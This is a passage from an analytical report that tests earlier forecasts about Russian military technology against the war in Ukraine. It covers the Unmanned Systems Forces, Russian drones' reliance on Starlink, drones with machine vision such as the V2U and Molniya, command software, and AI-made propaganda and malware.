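Bendett and colleagues partly anticipated the trend. Konaev quoted a forecast that Russian developers would concentrate on smaller, cheaper and more autonomous drones, and she advised NATO to work on detecting small tactical ones. Bendett warned that cheap Russian robots might force NATO to use up its own weapons. Ukraine faces a similar problem when it fires an expensive missile at a Geran drone. But Bendett was describing a future swarm operating on land, at sea and in the air, whereas Russia got a similar effect with large numbers of simple machines.

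### A separate branch of the armed forces

In 2021 drones belonged to the brigades and fleets that used them, and the largest structural change Bendett reported was a plan for separate squadrons of heavy long-range drones. Andrei Belousov, who replaced Shoigu as defence minister in May 2024, went much further that August by founding Rubicon, a single organisation for research, procurement, training and combat. FPRI estimates that Rubicon had 1,450 staff in 2025 and about 5,000 in 2026. It finds that the rapid growth has lowered the quality of recruits and strained support for Rubicon's units at the front.

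In December 2024 Belousov announced a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, for operations in the air, on land and at sea. Ukraine had created its own that year. The Russian branch's deputy commander declared it established on 12 November 2025, and Colonel General Denis Lyamin has led it since 2026. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Polish analyst's work, identifies eight brigades whose place in the chain of command is known. Six serve with regional groupings of forces, and two belong to the supreme commander's reserve. The place of four more brigades is still unconfirmed. Russia is also forming drone battalions inside artillery and engineer brigades, so the new branch adds to the older arrangement without replacing it.

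Belousov said in June 2026 that the new troops were three times as effective as conventional units, according to *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The claim is hard to use as evidence because it depends on what the ministry counted. Also, a new force that takes the best operators and equipment from other units would look better than them even if the reorganisation itself had achieved nothing.

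### Satellites and Starlink

In his chapter on space, Pavel Podvig called Russia's military dependence on satellites "rather modest" and expected it to stay that way for a considerable time, although he thought the armed forces would rely more on GLONASS for navigation. Russian satellite communications were weak, and he noted that two of the low-orbit systems could not support continuous contact between users.

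Russian forces got around this weakness by using Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite network, which provides fast internet from more than 10,000 satellites in low orbit. Ukraine had authorised access, but Russian units obtained terminals illicitly and first used them for communications at the front. ISW reports that they began mounting the terminals on Molniya drones in November and December 2025, and on the BM-35, a larger one-way attack drone, in January 2026.

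A satellite link does not weaken as the drone flies farther from its operator, and it is hard to jam from the ground. Cheap drones could now hit moving vehicles far beyond their usual range. In January, Russian crews attacked traffic on the main road between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, in some cases more than 70 kilometres behind the front. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, estimated that Starlink extended the range of the BM-35 from a reported 200 kilometres to as much as 500.

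On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian use of Starlink in Ukraine at the Ukrainian government's request, and within days only registered terminals worked there. Ukrainian military spokesmen in the Zaporizhzhia area soon reported fewer FPV strikes and fewer assaults. ISW also noted that Rubicon had stopped giving the locations of its strikes. This is weaker evidence of the block's effect, since a military unit can have many reasons to withhold locations.

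Russia had no good substitute for Starlink. CSIS reports that its domestic Yamal network had four working satellites and could not handle video from drones. A planned alternative, Rassvet, was supposed to have 156 satellites by the end of 2026. Russia launched a batch of 16 in March, and one failed within three months.

Podvig was therefore right about Russia's own satellites but underestimated how much its forces would need satellites in general. He seems to have assumed that Russia's dependence on space would grow only as fast as it built its own systems. Russia also relies on foreign satellites for reconnaissance. CSIS considers satellite images the main basis for Russia's strikes deep inside Ukraine, and Russia has bought many of them from Chinese companies because it has only about six imaging satellites of its own.

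The dependence was only partial. After the cut-off, Russia kept attacking with fibre-optic drones near the front and with Gerans that relayed signals to one another, and a Ukrainian spokesman in the south reported more glide bombs. Russia mainly lost the ability to hit moving targets far behind the front with cheap drones. The commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade thought Russia would need about six months to find an alternative.

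## Artificial intelligence in weapons, jamming and command

With software that could find targets by itself, Russian drones would not need the radio and satellite links that Ukraine and SpaceX can cut. In her Chatham House chapter *Military applications of artificial intelligence* (2021), Margarita Konaev examined how close Russia was to such software and to other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

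### Konaev's argument

Konaev noted that between 2010 and 2018, US researchers published 58 times as many papers as Russian researchers on machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples, and 42 times as many on computer vision. Russia also had few private AI companies, struggled to keep talented people, and had only the beginnings of a chip industry. Konaev therefore doubted that it could write the algorithms for sophisticated jamming systems, produce heavy combat robots in quantity, or use AI in cyber and information operations to strategic effect.

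She still thought NATO would be unwise to discount Russian AI. Russian officers, in her account, treat AI as a way to improve methods they already use, whereas Americans tend to expect new technology to solve strategic problems. Russia also tests new equipment in combat sooner than the United States, because it tolerates more accidents or perhaps cares less about the laws of war. Russia therefore "does not need to be an AI superpower" to use AI against NATO, which applies the report's "good enough" argument to software.

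The publication figures are weaker grounds for doubt than they look, because they measure how much a country contributes to new methods, and most of those methods are public. An army that wants software to recognise trucks can take a model published by others and train it on pictures of trucks.

Konaev looked at electronic warfare, unmanned vehicles, and cyber and information operations. Her main example in electronic warfare was the RB-109A Bylina, a system that reportedly chooses its own jamming targets. She agreed with Bendett that unmanned vehicles were still generally operated by remote control.

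Konaev compared two cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid. In December 2015 the attackers needed a human operator for each substation. In 2016 a malicious program called CRASHOVERRIDE found the circuit-breaker controls and operated them automatically. The program did not use machine learning, and Konaev wrote that it "remains to be seen" what machine learning would add. She also expected AI to make it easier to produce fake accounts and false content on a large scale.

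### Two reassessments during the war

Two of her co-authors returned to the subject after the invasion. Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), a study for a research group at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, found that Russia's leaders were pursuing military AI with growing urgency. They hoped it would narrow the gap with the West and feared that their rivals would develop it first. The priorities she identified range from command and logistics to nuclear weapons and influence operations, which suggests that Russia had not really chosen between them.

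Zysk also noted that Russian writers distinguish automation, which Soviet engineers were already building into missiles and radars, from "intellectualisation", which means adding machine learning. Russia is more advanced in automation, so a weapon that officials describe as having AI may contain little or no machine learning. She was very unsure whether Russia could adopt military AI widely in the short or medium term, because the war had worsened the structural problems she described in 2021. But she did not think these problems justified dismissing Russia's ambitions.

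Samuel Bendett wrote *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He found it difficult to tell whether Russia had used any AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, partly because Russia had published less since the invasion. Russian military writers expected machines to replace people in combat eventually, but wanted humans to stay "firmly in the loop" in the near term. Bendett expected Russia to lag behind the United States and China, and warned that the fear of falling behind might lead Moscow to take greater risks with AI.

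### What became of Bylina

According to the news reports that Konaev cited, Bylina identifies enemy radios, radars and satellites, selects how to suppress them, and sends orders to Russian jamming stations. UAS Vision's *Russian AI Drone-Killer Destroyed in Ukraine by a Drone* describes it as a set of receivers on five trucks that directs other units' jammers.

The Bylina system certainly exists. Russia first tested it in the Zapad exercise of 2017, according to the defence ministry's account in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Armed Forces Test and Refine Electronic Warfare Capability*. DFRLab's *#MinskMonitor* recounts that international monitors flying a small drone spotted a Bylina south-west of Luhansk, in territory outside Ukrainian control, on 28 July 2018. The evidence for the plan to finish deliveries by 2025 is weaker. The plan was reported by the newspaper *Izvestia*, citing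 unnamed defence ministry sources, and Interfax's *Russian Armed Forces to be supplied with AI-based electronic warfare systems* repeated the report in April 2020.

In October 2023 the Russian website www1.ru reported in *Видят даже спутники* (2023) that Bylina had apparently entered service, but that no official had confirmed its use at the front. Three months later a Ukrainian drone unit recorded what LB.ua's *Defence Forces first hit Russian Bylina electronic warfare system* (2024) called the first hit on one. The Telegram channel behind that story claimed that Russia had sent Bylina to the front early because it had lost so much other jamming equipment. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian Forces Destroy Rare Russian EW Vehicle RB-109A Bylina* attributes the loss of a Bylina vehicle, possibly the same one, to American-made HIMARS rockets.

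Russia therefore had some Bylinas in the field before 2025, but there is no good public evidence that it completed the deliveries or that the AI works as described. *Izvestia*'s experts predicted that the system would make electronic warfare 40 to 50 per cent more efficient, which means little without a measure of efficiency. Sightings and burnt-out trucks are evidence that the hardware exists, but in Zysk's terms Bylina could be capable automation with very little machine learning.

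Konaev expected AI to help Russia jam its enemies, but the best-documented use of AI in electronic warfare between Russia and Ukraine has been to help Russian drones withstand Ukrainian jamming.

### Drones with machine vision

As late as June 2025, ISW titled a survey of both armies' drones *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In a paper that December, the US Army command T2COM called Russia's deployment of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient".

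The simplest and most common kind of machine vision guides a drone at the end of an attack. The operator chooses a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood-and-foam drone, now has this function. The software follows contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and 400 Lancets.

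The Lancet has a similar function. One operator said in an interview that a feature he called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, image-analysis software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, offers for civilian drones. ZALA has said that Lancets hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person was probably steering the Lancets.

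The V2U, a small attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, appears to be much more autonomous. Its software reportedly searches the camera image for vehicles, infrastructure and people, and selects a target without an operator. The software uses YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition model that the drone's developers trained for this task.

Most of what outsiders know about the V2U comes from Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered drones. Drones from June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, so an operator could have had some control. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

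"Likely" is a reasonable word for the claim that the V2U chooses its own targets. The missing modem shows that nobody was steering it, but a Geran flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either. The evidence for the claim therefore depends on a software analysis that comes from one side in the war.

Claims that V2Us cooperate in swarms are less certain. Observers have seen six or seven flying together and regrouping after a loss. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise markings on one another's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. It also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, and attacked. V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a human operator may have redirected the group. CSIS found no evidence that Russia had ever used the more elaborate swarms that the drone maker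 Kronstadt advertised in 2021.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that its software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The drone failed to get around a building on the way, according to The Insider.

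On this account, a person had already decided to attack a civilian site, and the software did not select the victims. The phrase "guided entirely by AI" fits the end of the flight better than the decision to attack.

The investigators found that the Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas, and that the group of about six that included this drone transmitted no radio signals. The drones carried small, unencrypted Nvidia computers, so the investigators could read the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that they said listed the types of object it would attack.

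Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but the account of the code comes only from Ukrainians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Semafor, Meduza and The Insider all relied on the New York Times, so they do not independently confirm the claim. The evidence that Russia is testing drones that pick their own targets is strong because it comes from many recovered aircraft of two types. The evidence about this drone is good but one-sided. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine is testing similar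 weapons in Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

Russia's official position is that losing meaningful human control over autonomous weapons would be unacceptable. Moscow nevertheless opposes any binding treaty on them, as Zysk recorded, and in July 2022 its representatives told the United Nations that such weapons could reduce strikes on civilians. That argument is hard to reconcile with tests on petrol stations. Bendett found a preference for keeping humans in the loop in Russian military writing in 2024, but these tests still took place two years later.

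### Does Russia lead in drone AI?

In September 2026 Serhiy Beskrestnov told DOU, a Ukrainian technology publication, that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of AI-powered drones. Press accounts of the interview describe him as an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky. He had stopped assisting the defence ministry in July, after Fedorov's dismissal, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026*.

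His claim was mainly about scale. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he said that Ukraine had been the first to use AI to search for targets and had prototypes of its own attack drones. But Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone and sent it to the whole front, and Ukraine had no comparably cheap drone. Kurs' *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* reports the same contrast.

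CSIS's finding about the Molniya supports Beskrestnov if "AI" includes software that follows a target a person has chosen. There is much less evidence that drones that choose their own targets are common along the whole front. Two months earlier, he had said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia had only begun fitting AI to ordinary Molniyas. He knows the subject well, but as an adviser who wants Ukraine to catch up, he also has a reason to stress how far behind it is.

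He thought it was only a matter of time before Russia's Shahed-type drones used AI to identify targets. United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes one that already had machine vision, but used it to guide its final approach.

A Russian lead in this technology would not mean a lead in drone warfare generally. After a large Ukrainian raid on Moscow in May, the Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that Ukraine's drone programmes had begun to outperform Russia's at every level.

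### From one command system to many small programs

For two decades Russia tried to build a single automated command system that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons at every level, but front-line units never received a complete working version, according to Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (CSIS). The defence ministry wrote detailed standards and in 2013 adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux. A version of the command system for tactical units reached production by 2018, but its data links proved unreliable and easy to disrupt. Bondar blames the Soviet-era institutes that run such projects, which are good at building missiles and jammers but poor at software, and still collect users' requirements largely on paper questionnaires.

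Soldiers made do with civilian apps. They planned routes and marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map for hikers, until a version containing spyware began to circulate in early 2025. They shared drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers, and many kept doing so after Russia banned it in 2024.

Developers outside the government then wrote programs for specific military tasks. The most important is Glaz/Groza, which reached the first units in early 2024. A drone operator marks the target on a screen, then marks where each shell lands, and the software turns these marks into instructions for the gunners. CSIS reports that this has cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

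Glaz/Groza is a faster version of the reconnaissance-fire contour that Bendett considered so dangerous in 2021. CSIS describes nothing in it that requires AI, so the clearest improvement in Russian command and control during the war seems to have come from ordinary software.

In August 2025 Belousov announced the ministry's own system, Svod, which is supposed to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield. Trials were due that autumn. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* treats Svod as a sign of how digital systems are changing command in practice, but CSIS could not establish whether it was a new design or an old project under another name. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

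Where these programs do use AI, developers mostly start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. CSIS names the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen, as well as the YOLO family that the V2U uses. The number of Russian research papers was therefore a poor guide to the AI that Russia could put on a drone.

The evidence is much better for image recognition than for language models. Russian specialists rate their military image and sound analysis at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, and their language processing at only 1 to 3. Language models have an obvious military use, because paperwork takes up more than 55 per cent of the time commanders spend planning and running operations. But the armed forces had no certified system for this work. CSIS expects them to adapt civilian models, largely on the basis of job advertisements from civilian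 companies.

### Combat as a source of training data

AI often fails in conditions unlike those it was trained for. Konaev therefore argued that Russia's experience of testing weapons in Syria and Ukraine could provide valuable data for training better systems. Bendett and colleagues were more cautious in their joint summary, writing that Russia "could gain an edge" if it managed to test the new technologies in combat.

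Confirming the claim would require showing that Russia recorded and labelled combat data, that developers trained software on it, and that the resulting weapons performed better. To gain an edge, Russia would also have to do this better than its opponents.

There is some evidence that Russia now records the data. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a central database of the losses that drones inflict. In a ministry video from that August, staff showed him software that gathers operators' reports and links each operator's footage to a personal number. The footage also goes into datasets for training AI. CSIS thinks the video is probably part propaganda, but accepts that the numbers make it impossible to falsify results. That conclusion is too strong, because a number identifies the operator and not what the drone hit. Belousov's order came almost ten years after Russia intervened in Syria. If this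 was Russia's first central effort of the kind, much of the earlier experience may never have become usable data.

There is less evidence that the data has improved weapons. CSIS reports that ZALA appears to have retrained the Lancet's software on larger and better datasets, but nobody has published a comparison of its accuracy before and after. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality". If he is right, one of Russia's most autonomous weapons was trained on simulated images rather than combat footage. Ukraine also has years of drone footage from the same war, so any Russian advantage is more likely to be over NATO countries that are not fighting.

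### Influence and cyber operations

Konaev's forecast about fake accounts came true fairly soon. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced action against 968 X accounts in a Russian network that had used AI software to invent American users. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that Russian groups were using its models to write comments and articles, but that this had not meaningfully increased their audience.

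The best-documented recent case involves footage from the front line. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) identified at least 35 videos between June and August 2026 in which somebody had apparently used AI to add Russian soldiers and flags to real footage of Ukrainian settlements. The videos supported false claims that Russia had captured territory. Detection software rated at least ten of them as altered with high confidence, and linked such footage to two publicly available models, OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance. Some of the fakes were crude, including one in which a flag melts into a roof.

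ISW calls the videos part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable, but most of its evidence points to bloggers and individual units acting for themselves. Some units may have wanted to convince their superiors that they had met a deadline. A Russian source claimed that a general dismissed a regimental commander and one of his battalion commanders after such a video appeared. Senior officers and official channels repeated false claims of captured territory, so the fakes were useful to Moscow even if it did not order them. The videos also added to the false reports Russian commanders received from their subordinates.

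Konaev listed code that needs less human direction among the possible benefits of machine learning for cyber operations. The closest match to this forecast is a malicious program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025. It used the language model Qwen to generate commands to run on infected computers. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. The program depended on a commercial online service to reach the model, so the company running that service could cut it off.
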